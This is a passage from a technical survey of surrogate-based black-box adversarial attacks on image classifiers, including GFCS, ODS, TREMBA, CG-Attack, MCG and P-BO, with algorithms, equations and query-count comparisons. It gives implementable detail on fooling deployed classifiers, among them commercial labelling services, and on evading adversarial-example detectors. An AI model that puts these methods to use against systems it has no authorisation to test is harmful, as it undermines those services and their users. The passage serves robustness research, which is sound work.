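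A few reference models give only a few gradients, so the attack also uses dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units. Dropout is normally a training technique, but here it turns one reference model into many slightly different ones, each with its own gradient. The proportion of units switched off rises from 5% to 50% during the attack, so early rounds use nearly intact models and later rounds cover a wider range of directions. Yan and colleagues found that adding random vectors to the subspace did not help much, as expected from the $1/D$ figure.

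The table shows how dropout and training data affected attacks on CIFAR-10. The attacks had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and used AlexNet and four VGG networks as reference models. Each cell gives the mean number of queries, the median in brackets, and the failure rate.

| Images used to train the reference models | No dropout | Dropout up to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000, none used to train the target | 519 (48), 9.6% | 392 (60), 0.3% |
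| 10,000, none used to train the target | 239 (16), 3.2% | 212 (22), 0.3% |
| 50,000, the target's own training set | 59 (12), 1.4% | 111 (14), 0.2% |

Dropout nearly eliminated the failures but slightly increased the number of queries on typical images. Dropout matters most when the reference models are poor. Even models trained on 2,000 images beat Bandits, which averaged 713 queries (median 266) and failed on 1.2% of images. The last row differs from the others in both the number of training images and their overlap with the target's, so the table doesn't isolate either effect. Using several models mattered surprisingly little, since a single VGG-19 with dropout averaged 400 queries.

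For ImageNet, Yan and colleagues trained three small ResNets on about 75,000 images that the target had not seen in training. Against Inception v3, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, Subspace Attack used a median of 96 queries and a mean of 462, and failed on 1.1% of images. Bandits used a median of 222 and a mean of 887, and failed on 4.2%. On SENet, a more accurate classifier, the median was 66 for Subspace Attack and 300 for Bandits. These are large improvements over Bandits, which Subspace Attack builds on, but Square Attack averages about 200 queries on Inception v3 under the same budget without a surrogate.

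### Output-diversified sampling

A loss gradient is only one of the directions that a surrogate can supply. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, obtain many more by using all of its class scores. Their method, output-diversified sampling (ODS), draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each of the $C$ classes and takes the gradient of the weighted sum of the scores. If $s(x)$ is the list of the surrogate's scores and $w$ the list of weights, the search direction is

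$$d_{\text{ODS}} = \frac{\nabla\,(w^{\top} s(x))}{\|\nabla\,(w^{\top} s(x))\|} = \frac{J^{\top} w}{\|J^{\top} w\|} .$$

Here $J$ is the surrogate's Jacobian, a table with one row per class, each row being the gradient of that class's score.

These directions span everything to which the surrogate responds. A small change $\delta$ to the image changes the scores by about $J\delta$, which is zero if $\delta$ is perpendicular to every row of $J$. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes, so on a 299 by 299 color image it responds to at most 1,000 of the image's 268,203 dimensions. The gradient of any loss computed from the scores also lies in the span of the rows, called the row space or coimage.

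The target is also insensitive to most directions, but not necessarily the same ones as the surrogate. With $d = 1{,}000$, an ODS direction beats a random one if the surrogate's row space contains more than about 0.4% of the target's squared gradient. If it contained 10%, an ODS direction would capture about 27 times as much of the squared gradient as a random one, assuming for simplicity that ODS samples the row space evenly.

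Tashiro and colleagues tested whether the directions transfer from a surrogate, VGG-19, to a target, ResNet-50. With perturbations of equal size, the mean distance between the target's outputs for different perturbations was 0.79 with ODS and 0.07 with Gaussian noise. ODS did not produce diverse outputs when the surrogates had random weights, so its advantage depends on what the surrogate has learned.

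They then replaced the fixed directions in SimBA with ODS directions. With four surrogates, SimBA-ODS averaged 242 queries for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, compared with 909 for SimBA using fixed wave patterns. For targeted attacks, the averages were 3,503 and 7,114. With one surrogate, the untargeted average varied widely with the choice of model, from 274 for ResNet-34 to 660 for VGG-19. ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 together averaged 223, slightly better than all four, because the attack draws surrogates at random and so wastes some queries on the weaker ones.

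In untargeted attacks, whether ODS beats Square Attack depends on the norm. Tashiro and colleagues also used ODS directions in the RGF estimator (ODS-RGF), again with four surrogates. Under an $\ell_2$ budget of 5, ODS-RGF averaged 144 queries and Square Attack 647. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, ODS-RGF averaged 78 and Square Attack 60. ODS-RGF saved more queries in targeted attacks, averaging 1,285 to Square Attack's 11,647 under $\ell_2$ and 1,242 to its 2,317 under $\ell_\infty$. In the targeted $\ell_\infty$ attacks, however, ODS-RGF failed on 2.3% of images and Square Attack on none.

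Tashiro and colleagues found a limit to restricted search when they trained the surrogates on 100 ImageNet classes that included none of the attacked images' classes. Untargeted SimBA-ODS still needed only 491 queries on average. But targeted attacks averaged 6,925, hardly fewer than the 7,114 needed without surrogates, and their success rate fell from 97.0% to 94.7%. They suspect that the search gets trapped because it never leaves the surrogates' subspace, and suggest switching temporarily to random directions when progress stalls.

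### GFCS

Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, argue that earlier attacks trusted the transfer gradient too little. Their algorithm, GFCS (for "Gradient First, Coimage Second"), uses ODS only as a fallback:

1. Pick an untried surrogate at random and compute its loss gradient at the current image, scaled to unit length. The loss is the runner-up class's score minus the top class's score, with both classes chosen by the target's ranking.
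2. Take a step of length 2 along this gradient, pull the result back inside the budget if necessary, and query the target. If the target's loss has risen, keep the new image. If not, try the same step backwards.
3. If both fail, try the next surrogate. When none are left, draw ODS directions from randomly chosen surrogates and test them in the same way until one raises the loss.
4. After any successful step, make every surrogate available again and return to the first step.

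The attack ends when the target's answer changes or the queries run out. It never estimates the target's gradient, so it needs neither $\alpha$ nor a weight.

Lord and colleagues tested GFCS on 2,000 images per target with ResNet-152 as the only surrogate. They set the $\ell_2$ budget to $\sqrt{0.001D}$, about 12 for a 224 by 224 image, and allowed 10,000 queries. On VGG-16, 99.9% of attacks succeeded, with a median of 6 queries. The median was 4 on ResNet-50 and 18 on Inception v3, where 98.6% of attacks succeeded.

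The median does not reflect how much the attack relies on the fallback for harder images. Without ODS, the success rate fell to 58.55% on VGG-16, 75.90% on ResNet-50 and 38.25% on Inception v3. For images that needed the fallback, the attack typically used about ten times as many queries on ODS directions as on loss gradients. In targeted attacks, more than half of the images needed the fallback, even with four surrogates.

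The version without ODS gets stuck where the target's loss curves too much over a step of length 2, or where the edge of the perturbation budget cuts the step short. Poor alignment between the two models' gradients is not enough to explain this, because if the target's loss were linear, a step either forwards or backwards along the transfer gradient would raise it unless the two gradients were exactly perpendicular. This behaviour fits the objection in *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (2024) that surrogate gradients are local and can mislead.

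Using four surrogates (VGG-19, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v2) halved the median number of queries on Inception v3 from 18 to 9. The fallback also became less important, since loss gradients alone now succeeded on 98.65% of images for VGG-16, 96.50% for ResNet-50 and 80.20% for Inception v3. Part of this gain may come from similar architectures, because VGG-19 closely resembles VGG-16 and ResNet-34 closely resembles ResNet-50, while none of the surrogates closely resembles Inception v3.

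Lord and colleagues also asked whether the attacker needs a surrogate during the attack, or could work out a good set of directions beforehand and reuse it on every image. They collected class-score gradients from many images, extracted their principal components, and had SimBA search along these in order of importance. These directions worked better than single pixels or the principal components of the photographs, but no better than SimBA's standard wave patterns. GFCS needed far fewer queries than SimBA did with any of these fixed sets, so a surrogate helps in large part by giving a direction suited to the current image.

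They conclude that surrogates are probably necessary for this level of performance. That is plausible for $\ell_2$ attacks but does not hold under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, where Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, needs a median of one query on VGG-16. The $\ell_\infty$ budget is looser, though, since changing every pixel value by 0.05 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 19.

### How much of the gain comes from settings

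Lord and colleagues re-ran earlier attacks on the same images with different settings. The table gives the median number of queries with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. Success rates ranged from 95.1% to 100%.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-ODS, step length 0.2 (original) | 117 | 91.5 | 275 |
| SimBA-ODS, step length 2 | 15 | 11 | 36 |
| P-RGF, original settings | 128 | 62 | 282 |
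| P-RGF, ODS-RGF's settings | 48 | 16 | 90 |
| ODS-RGF | 44 | 33 | 77 |
| GFCS | 6 | 4 | 18 |

Making SimBA-ODS's steps ten times longer cut its median query count by a factor of about eight, and GFCS's median was lower by a further factor of two to three. Most of the gap between the published SimBA-ODS and GFCS therefore comes from step length, and the rest from trying the loss gradient first. LeBA, which also trains its surrogate to imitate the target, came closest to GFCS, with medians of 8 queries on VGG-16 and 27 on Inception v3.

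Longer steps save queries partly by using more of the perturbation budget. In the experiments by Tashiro and colleagues, SimBA-ODS with short steps produced a median perturbation of length 1.4 on ResNet-50, which is shorter than a single full GFCS step. Both lengths are far inside a budget of 12, so the longer step does better on a benchmark that counts only queries, but an attacker who wanted the smallest possible perturbation might prefer the shorter one.

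The P-RGF rows are harder to interpret because the step length changes at the same time as the number of random directions per estimate, which falls from 50 to 10. The number of directions probably matters a lot. ODS-RGF's medians are all multiples of 11, which fits an attack that spends ten queries on directions and one more at each step, so the attack succeeded on half of the images within three to seven steps. At 50 directions per estimate, three steps would take more than 150 queries.

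With matching settings on ResNet-50, P-RGF had a median of 16 queries, compared with 33 for ODS-RGF. Tashiro and colleagues had found ODS-RGF better on the same target, with a mean of 133 queries compared with 211 for P-RGF. The two papers used different surrogates, but the ranking could also differ between medians and means because P-RGF skips its random queries whenever the estimated alignment is high. Easy images then need very few queries, but the hard images that dominate a mean benefit little.

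### Searching over mixtures of surrogates

Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, reduced the search to 20 dimensions, one for each surrogate. Their attack, BASES, gives every surrogate a weight and runs projected gradient steps on the weighted sum of the surrogates' losses. These steps require no queries. BASES then submits the resulting image to the target. If the image fails, BASES raises and lowers one weight, builds a new image for each setting, queries the target with both and keeps the better one.

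All attacks had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255, with a limit of 50 queries for BASES and 500 for the rival attacks. In targeted attacks on three ImageNet classifiers, BASES averaged 1.8 to 3.0 queries and succeeded on 95.9% to 99.7% of images, while GFCS averaged 76 to 101 queries and succeeded on 89.1% to 95.2%. In untargeted attacks, BASES averaged 1.2 queries and GFCS 14 to 16, and both almost always succeeded.

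Most of BASES's strength comes from plain transfer with many surrogates. The 20 surrogates used against VGG-19 included two other VGG networks. The first image, built with equal weights, already produced the target class 54% of the time, and adjusting the weights raised this to 96% within 50 queries. The method also shifts much of the computation to the attacker's computer, where building each image with 20 surrogates took about 18 seconds on a single graphics card.

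### Using a surrogate to choose pixels

Some attacks take only a location from the surrogate and measure the direction of change by querying the target. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) presents ECLIPSE, a targeted attack that starts by running Grad-CAM on the surrogate. This produces a saliency map, which highlights the regions that most influenced the surrogate's classification. ECLIPSE samples pixel values inside the highlighted area, nudges each one and queries the target to measure the effect. It then blurs the measurements to spread each one to neighbouring pixels, takes a step, and keeps the result if the score for the attacker's chosen class has risen. The area shrinks towards the most salient regions as the attack goes on. If it becomes too small, or the attacker has already sampled most of it, the search returns to the whole image.

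Panebianco and colleagues tested ECLIPSE by making a ResNet classify cats as dogs, with DenseNet-201 as the surrogate. The median attack took 8,125 queries, compared with 9,880 without the surrogate and 12,870 without the blurring. The surrogate's saliency map reduced the query count by 18%, about half the reduction from blurring. The experiment covers only one pair of classes, and they do not claim that ECLIPSE is the most query-efficient attack. They designed it mainly to survive image compression and avoid detection.

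*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) also uses the surrogate only to choose which pixels to change. It ranks pixels by the size of the surrogate's gradient and works down the list. At each pixel, it tries all eight ways of moving the three colour values up or down by the full budget, and keeps the best if it lowers the target's margin in favour of the correct class. On ResNet-50, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 and a limit of 20,000 queries, a ConvNeXt surrogate's ranking gave an average of 13,152 queries and 60.0% success, compared with 14,149 queries and 54.9% for a random order.

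Even when it ranked the pixels by the target's own gradient, the attack averaged 7,826 queries and succeeded 86.1% of the time. Knowing where to search therefore cannot save nearly as many queries as knowing which way to move, because the attack still needs eight queries for every pixel.

### Do low query counts show that networks are similar?

GFCS gets every direction from its surrogates and still needs only a handful of queries on most images. Lord and colleagues infer from this that the networks they tested are similar to one another in an important sense. A low query count alone does not show this, because the target could simply be easy to fool. For example, Square Attack's opening stripes often fool VGG-16, even though they don't come from a surrogate.

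Comparisons that hold the attack procedure fixed are better evidence. A surrogate's gradient at the current image works better than fixed sets of directions, and surrogates with random weights do not provide useful ODS directions. Both results suggest that trained networks share some sensitivities and that they acquire these through learning.

The surrogate's and target's gradients may still have little in common. If the target's loss were linear, six steps of length 2 along directions with an alignment of 0.05 would raise it as much as moving 0.6 along the true gradient. If that were enough to change the target's prediction, the attack would succeed in about six queries, even though the two gradients were almost perpendicular. A more robust target with a better-aligned surrogate could take the same number of queries. Query counts alone therefore cannot measure how similar the networks are,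 and they don't show how the networks compare on images far from the ones tested.

The networks in the main experiments had also all been trained in the ordinary way on the same photographs and the same 1,000 classes. Wang and colleagues tested GFCS under harder conditions, with an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation budget of 4/255 and a ConvNeXt surrogate that, unlike the targets, had apparently undergone adversarial training. GFCS succeeded on 71.5% of images for VGG-19, 42.2% for ResNet-50 and 24.0% for a vision transformer. The reported average of 12,217 queries on ResNet-50 appears to count each failure as the full 20,000 queries allowed, in which case successful attacks averaged about 1,600. The smaller perturbation budget and the mismatched surrogate could each explain much of the drop from the original results, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

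Matching the target's training method seems to matter more than matching its design. *RobustBlack* (2024) compared gradients on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that robust targets align better with robust surrogates than with ordinary ones, even when the architectures and sizes are very different. Tashiro and colleagues measured the effect on queries by attacking an adversarially trained ResNeXt-101. Without a surrogate, SimBA averaged 2,824 queries and succeeded on 89% of images. ODS directions from an ordinary ResNet-50 raised the average to 4,337 and lowered success to 80%, while directions from a robust ResNet-152 cut the average to 1,066 and raised success to 98%. Drawing on both surrogates at random averaged 1,304 queries, also with 98% success, so an attacker who does not know how the target was trained loses little by including both.

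## Searching the latent space of a generator trained on a surrogate

GFCS and similar attacks recompute the surrogate's gradient at every step, and that gradient describes the surrogate only near the current image. An attacker can also use the surrogate in advance to train a generator network. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-Based Embedding*, Huang and Zhang (2019) introduce TREMBA, which trains the generator to produce perturbations that fool the surrogate on tens of thousands of images. The generator builds each perturbation from a short list of numbers called a latent code, and the attacker then searches over codes instead of pixels.

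### TREMBA's two stages

The generator has two halves. An encoder $E$ compresses the image $x$ into a code $z = E(x)$, and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ expands the code into a perturbation

$$\delta = \varepsilon \tanh(\mathcal{D}(z)).$$

The tanh function squashes any number into the range −1 to 1, so no pixel value can move by more than $\varepsilon$, and the attack never has to pull the image back inside an $\ell_\infty$ budget. For ImageNet, the encoder halves the image's height and width four times and ends with eight channels, so a 224 by 224 colour image, with 150,528 pixel values, becomes a code of 1,568 numbers.

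The first stage trains the generator on the surrogate and needs no queries. Let $F_s(\cdot)_j$ be the surrogate's raw score for class $j$. To make the target answer with class $t$, the attacker trains the generator to minimise

$$\max\Big(\max_{j \neq t} F_s(x+\delta)_j - F_s(x+\delta)_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

over the training images. The difference inside is the lead of the strongest rival class over $t$. It turns negative once the surrogate answers $t$, but training keeps pushing until $t$ leads by $\kappa$. Huang and Zhang set $\kappa$ to 200, a very large lead, because perturbations that fool one network by a wide margin tend to transfer better. For untargeted attacks, the difference is the correct class's lead over its strongest rival.

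The second stage attacks the target, starting from $z_0 = E(x)$. The first query therefore tests the perturbation that the generator made for the surrogate. If it fails, NES takes over. It draws $b = 20$ Gaussian vectors $u_k$, queries the target with the perturbation decoded from each $z_i + \sigma u_k$, and updates the code by

$$z_{i+1} = z_i - \frac{\eta}{b\,\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{b} \ell_k\, u_k ,$$

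where $\ell_k$ is the same loss as before, now computed from the target's scores. This is ordinary NES except for what a random step does to the image. A small step $u$ in the code changes the perturbation by about $Ju$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of $\delta$ with respect to $z$. Each query thus tests a blend of patterns that the decoder has learned to draw.

### Fewer dimensions or better patterns?

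The code has about 1% as many dimensions as the image. By the formula for random directions, 20 queries capture about 1.3% of the squared gradient with respect to the code, compared with 0.013% with respect to the pixels. This helps little if the decoder cannot produce anything that fools the target.

*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018), an earlier attack, also searches over a small code but does not train its generator to produce adversarial perturbations. It trains an autoencoder to reproduce unlabelled photographs, then uses the decoder to turn short codes into perturbations, so no classifier influences which patterns the decoder can produce. On 50 ImageNet images, with a code 1.15% the size of the image, targeted attacks averaged 13,525 queries. Replacing the decoder with a bilinear resizer, which smoothly enlarges a small image, raised the average only to 14,229. The decoder helped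 more on small images, averaging 332 queries to the resizer's 813 at one setting on CIFAR-10. Reducing the dimension was essential on ImageNet, where the same attack on full-size images could not succeed within 200,000 queries.

Huang and Zhang tested whether TREMBA's advantage comes just from searching fewer dimensions. They shrank AutoZOOM's code to 512 numbers, a third of the size of TREMBA's. Success in untargeted attacks fell from about 95% to between 64% and 72%, and mean queries rose from roughly 4,400 to 17,700. If dimension explained the advantage, the smaller code should have helped. They also gave P-RGF a coarse grid to match TREMBA's dimension, and it needed more queries on three of the four targets.

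Small codes are clearly not enough by themselves, but this control doesn't fully isolate the effect of adversarial training. AutoZOOM's decoder has a different architecture because Huang and Zhang found TREMBA's unsuitable for AutoZOOM. TREMBA also starts from a perturbation made to fool the surrogate, while AutoZOOM does not. Training TREMBA's own network to reconstruct images would have been a cleaner test.

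### TREMBA on undefended networks

The main ImageNet test used four surrogates together (VGG-16, ResNet-18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet), an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03125 and a limit of 50,000 queries. The targeted attacks tried to make each network classify images as "tench", a kind of fish. The table gives the mean number of queries for targeted attacks, then for untargeted ones. "Transferred start" means the attack began from a perturbation computed on the surrogates by projected gradient steps.

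| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-34 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 12,283 / 924 | 14,418 / 1,255 | 12,538 / 1,235 | 10,276 / 872 |
| NES, transferred start | 6,854 / 441 | 8,737 / 827 | 8,627 / 838 | 9,375 / 733 |
| AutoZOOM | 40,195 / 5,184 | 39,681 / 3,754 | 37,628 / 4,567 | 39,689 / 4,213 |
| P-RGF, transferred start | 2,262 / 130 | 6,309 / 371 | 7,263 / 806 | 10,048 / 522 |
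| TREMBA | 853 / 88 | 1,206 / 183 | 1,124 / 172 | 1,210 / 61 |

In these means, Huang and Zhang included a penalty of 50,000 queries for every failure an attack had beyond the number for the most successful attack. TREMBA had the highest success rate in all the targeted tests, at 96% to 99%, so its targeted means include no penalty. For NES on VGG-19, the penalty raises the mean from about 10,850 to 12,283, which explains little of its gap with TREMBA. The penalty makes up most of AutoZOOM's means, because AutoZOOM reached the target class on only 26% to 32% of images. AutoZOOM was also designed to keep the $\ell_2$ size of the perturbation small, whereas this test limited the $\ell_\infty$ size.

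Starting NES from a transferred perturbation saved between 9% and 44% of queries in targeted attacks. TREMBA needed only about an eighth as many queries as NES with that start. Part of this further saving may come from a better starting perturbation, but searching over latent codes probably contributes a good deal, since targeted perturbations seldom transfer at the first attempt.

TREMBA also depends less on having a surrogate that resembles the target. VGG-19 has a close relative among the surrogates, but DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2 do not. On those two targets, P-RGF with a transferred start needed three to four times as many queries as on VGG-19, while TREMBA needed less than one and a half times as many. Huang and Zhang attribute this to the patterns the generator learns. Perturbations aimed at "tench" contain shapes like fish scales, and those aimed at birds contain something like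 feathers. Most networks presumably use these features to recognise the classes.

TREMBA also used fewer queries than CombOpt, a combinatorial search that uses no surrogate and is a stronger baseline than NES. CombOpt averaged 6,970 to 9,767 queries in the targeted tests, and TREMBA used roughly a sixth to a twelfth as many. In the untargeted tests, CombOpt averaged 499 to 569 queries, and TREMBA used roughly a third to a ninth as many.

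With the looser perturbation budget of 0.05, TREMBA averaged 224 to 443 queries for targeted attacks and 8 to 27 for untargeted ones. A failed first query leads to at least 20 more, so where the average was 8, the generator's first perturbation must have fooled at least about two-thirds of the images. At this budget, untargeted TREMBA is mostly a transfer attack that searches only when the first perturbation fails.

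Huang and Zhang also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, with a budget of 0.05 and at most 500 queries per image. TREMBA changed the top label on nine of ten images, with a mean of 8 queries. NES succeeded on seven, with a mean of 245 queries, or 114 from a transferred start. With only ten images, the difference in success rate could easily be chance. The gap in queries is more impressive, but it comes from the same tiny sample. Changing the top label is also a loose test of success for a service that returns many labels, because the new label may be correct too. Huang and Zhang report this problem with one of the rival attacks, whereas TREMBA changed a shark's top label to "green".

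Saving these queries takes a lot of preparation. Huang and Zhang trained the ImageNet generators on 49,000 images for 500 passes through the data. One generator works for all untargeted attacks, but targeted attacks need a separate one for each target class, so an attacker who wanted to be able to target any ImageNet class would have to train 1,000. Huang and Zhang suggest that a generator that takes the class as an extra input might remove the need for separate generators. Against adversarially trained networks, TREMBA succeeded on at most half of the images.

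### Flow models

Later methods mostly replace the encoder and decoder with a normalizing flow, a network that turns Gaussian noise into realistic data through a series of invertible steps. The attacker can therefore run the network backwards to find the code for a given image. *AdvFlow* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020) trains a flow $g$ only on clean images. The attack computes the code $g^{-1}(x)$ of the image $x$, uses NES to search for a nearby code that fools the target, and projects the decoded image back into the perturbation budget.

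AdvFlow uses no surrogate classifier, and its latent code has as many dimensions as the image, so it lacks both of TREMBA's advantages. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, it averaged 949 queries, while NAttack, which searches in much the same way but without the flow, averaged 238 on the same images.

AdvFlow's adversarial images are harder to detect because the flow turns independent random changes to the code into correlated pixel changes that follow the structure of the picture. On CIFAR-10, one detector scored 98 against NAttack, where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing, but only 67 against AdvFlow. It scored over 99 when the flow had random weights, so the concealment depends on the flow having learned what photographs look like. The advantage was smaller on photographs of house numbers, where the same detector scored 73 against NAttack and 65 against AdvFlow.

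CG-Attack brings the surrogate back. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution*, train a flow to generate perturbations for a given image:

$$\delta = g_{x,\phi}(\mu + \sigma \odot z_0), \qquad z_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Here $\phi$ contains the flow's weights, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ set the centre and spread of the codes. The attacker trains the flow to make a perturbation's probability proportional to $e^{-\lambda \mathcal{L}}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is its adversarial loss on the surrogates, so perturbations that come closer to fooling them become more likely. The training data can be random perturbations scored by the surrogates, so the attacker doesn't need to generate adversarial examples first.

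During the attack, CG-Attack keeps $\phi$ fixed and relearns $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for each image from the target's outputs. Feng and colleagues assume that different networks share roughly the same mapping from codes to perturbations and differ mainly in which codes produce successful attacks. Relearning $\mu$ and $\sigma$ should therefore make the attack less sensitive to a poor match between the surrogates and the target.

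They tested this on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, training on three networks to attack the fourth. The table gives the success rate of untargeted attacks and the mean number of queries over the successful ones. SignHunter, which estimates only the signs of the gradient, uses no surrogate.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | SqueezeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
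| SignHunter | 278, 100% | 285, 100% | 219, 100% | 316, 100% |
| P-RGF | 528, 96.1% | 466, 97.3% | 336, 97.3% | 464, 94.7% |
| AdvFlow | 746, 96.7% | 695, 99.3% | 1,023, 95.5% | 894, 99.2% |
| TREMBA | 332, 100% | 247, 96.7% | 196, 97.6% | 272, 97.3% |
| CG-Attack | 210, 97.3% | 139, 100% | 77, 99.4% | 133, 99.3% |

CG-Attack has the lowest mean query count on every network, but counting each failure as 10,000 queries raises its mean on ResNet-18 to about 475, well above SignHunter's 278. On the other three networks, it still uses between a third and a half fewer queries than SignHunter. Counted the same way, TREMBA has a higher mean than SignHunter on all four.

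That is much worse than the 8 to 27 queries that Huang and Zhang reported for TREMBA with the same budget. Their surrogates included close relatives of two of their targets, but the other two targets took only 19 and 8 queries, so similarity between surrogate and target can't be the whole explanation. Feng and colleagues used different targets, fewer surrogates and images from only ten classes, and any of these might matter. In *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 black-box attacks, Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) developed a framework for judging when results like these, from different papers, can be compared.

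Feng and colleagues also tested how much CG-Attack depends on sharing the target's training data. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 30 to 82 queries when the surrogates and the target had the same training set, 61 to 128 when they had different images of the same classes, and 104 to 137 when they had no classes in common. With no shared classes, SignHunter averaged 138 to 166 queries, so CG-Attack's lead shrank to between 12% and 25%. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries would put SignHunter ahead on three of the four networks.

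In a test on Imagga, another commercial labelling service, CG-Attack removed the original top three labels from 17 of 20 images within 500 queries. SimBA did so on 14 and TREMBA on 13.

### Adapting the generator to each image

A generator trained on thousands of images may not suit the one that the attacker cares about. MCG, presented by Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, trains a flow that a few further steps of training can adapt to any image. For each of $n$ images in a batch, MCG takes four training steps on the surrogate, starting from the shared weights $\varphi$ and ending at image-specific weights $\varphi_i$. It then moves the shared weights towards the average result:

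$$\varphi \leftarrow \varphi + \frac{\beta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\varphi_i - \varphi).$$

After many batches, $\varphi$ is a good starting point for fine-tuning on a new image. During an attack, MCG also adjusts the last three layers of the surrogate to match the target's outputs on past queries, and fine-tunes the generator on the adjusted surrogate. MCG then passes a perturbation, or a distribution of them, to an existing query attack as its starting point.

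Yin and colleagues combined MCG with Square Attack, an unusually informative test because Square Attack is so strong without a surrogate. On four CIFAR-10 networks, with one ResNet-18 as the surrogate, Square Attack alone averaged 166 to 342 untargeted queries. Starting from MCG's perturbation cut this to between 30 and 58, less than a fifth as many, and every attack succeeded. The median was one query, so MCG's first perturbation fooled at least half of the images. That figure apparently excludes the query for the target's scores on the unmodified image, which MCG uses in fine-tuning. The surrogate and the targets also shared a training set, and this comparison alone cannot show how many queries an ordinary transferred perturbation would have saved.

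CG-Attack averaged 94 to 386 queries in the same experiments, similar to Square Attack. The CG-Attack paper reported 30 to 82 on CIFAR-10 with three surrogates instead of one. A flow trained on a single network may therefore transfer much worse, although other settings differed too.

DifAttack also uses an autoencoder, but trains it on pairs of clean and adversarial images to separate visual features, which encode what the picture looks like, from adversarial features, which encode whatever misleads a classifier. The attacker holds the visual features fixed and uses queries to search only over the adversarial ones.

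### How the generator attacks compare in 2026

*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) tests AdvFlow, DifAttack, CG-Attack and MCG on 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with a limit of only 100 queries per image. The four are baselines for the paper's own attack, which edits the background, weather or materials in a photograph and doesn't limit the size of the change. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks. Swin and DeiT are transformers, and MambaVision belongs to a newer family built around state-space models, which process an image as a sequence.

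| Attack | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Swin | DeiT | MambaVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFlow | 18.6 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| DifAttack | 46.7 | 17.2 | 23.9 | 25.4 | 17.2 |
| CG-Attack | 44.0 | 22.2 | 19.5 | 16.3 | 13.4 |
| MCG | 82.6 | 49.4 | 23.8 | 26.6 | 20.9 |

MCG is the best of the four overall, but its large lead on ResNet-50 disappears on the transformers, where DifAttack does equally well. Yin and colleagues used a ResNet-50 as MCG's surrogate on ImageNet. If Song and colleagues kept that choice, MCG was attacking a near-copy of the network it was trained on in the first column. That would explain both its lead there and why its successful attacks averaged only 4 queries, compared with 31 on Swin and 35 on DeiT.

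The comparison includes no strong attack that works without a surrogate. Krone and colleagues found that one such attack, Square Attack, took a median of 102 queries on ViT-B/16, another transformer, so it fooled nearly half of their images within 100 queries. The networks and settings differ, but MCG's 24% to 27% on transformers gives little reason to think that a generator trained on a surrogate would beat Square Attack on them.

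The generators also take far more computation than Square Attack, which needs no training. Song and colleagues measured about 19 hours of preparation for MCG and 4 hours for CG-Attack. MCG then took over 17 minutes per image and CG-Attack about 12, even with a limit of 100 queries.

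## Modelling the target's whole loss and updating the surrogate

A surrogate's gradient at an image is informative only near that image, but the attacker can compute the surrogate's loss at any image within the perturbation budget without querying the target. Prior-guided Bayesian optimisation (P-BO), the attack in *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*, uses the surrogate's loss function as its first estimate of the target's and corrects that estimate using the query results. Other attacks correct the surrogate itself by training it on the target's outputs.

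### How P-BO models the loss

Bayesian optimisation looks for the maximum of a function that takes a lot of time or other resources to evaluate. It fits a statistical model to the values seen so far, uses the model to choose the next point, and refits the model after each new value. The usual model is a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and its uncertainty at every point.

A Gaussian process needs a kernel $k(x, x')$, a function that sets how closely the loss at one image should resemble the loss at another. P-BO uses a standard kernel that falls smoothly with the distance between the images. Suppose the attacker has queried $T$ images and $y$ lists their losses. Let $K$ be the table of kernel values between every pair of queried images, and $k(x)$ the list of kernel values between a new image $x$ and each of them. If the process has a mean of zero, its prediction $m$ and standard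 deviation $s$ are

$$m(x) = k(x)^{\top} K^{-1} y, \qquad s^2(x) = k(x,x) - k(x)^{\top} K^{-1} k(x).$$

Far from every queried image, the prediction returns to zero and the uncertainty rises to its maximum. Adding a noise term to $K$ allows for unreliable answers. This makes little difference for most classifiers but would matter a lot if people gave the answers.

P-BO's acquisition rule then picks the image with the highest value of $m(x) + \beta s(x)$ as the next query. A large $\beta$ favours images whose predicted loss is uncertain, while a small one favours images with a high predicted loss. Finding this maximum takes 50 gradient steps on the attacker's own computer and no queries.

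P-BO replaces the mean of zero with the surrogate's loss, $f_s$. If $y_s$ lists the surrogate's losses at the queried images, the prediction becomes

$$m(x) = f_s(x) + k(x)^{\top} K^{-1}(y - y_s),$$

while the uncertainty stays the same. The process now models only the difference between the two networks' losses. If the target's loss at a queried image is 0.3 higher than the surrogate's, for example, the prediction there rises by 0.3, and predictions for nearby images rise by less. If the two losses were identical, the model would be right everywhere before the first query.

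### When a surrogate is worse than none

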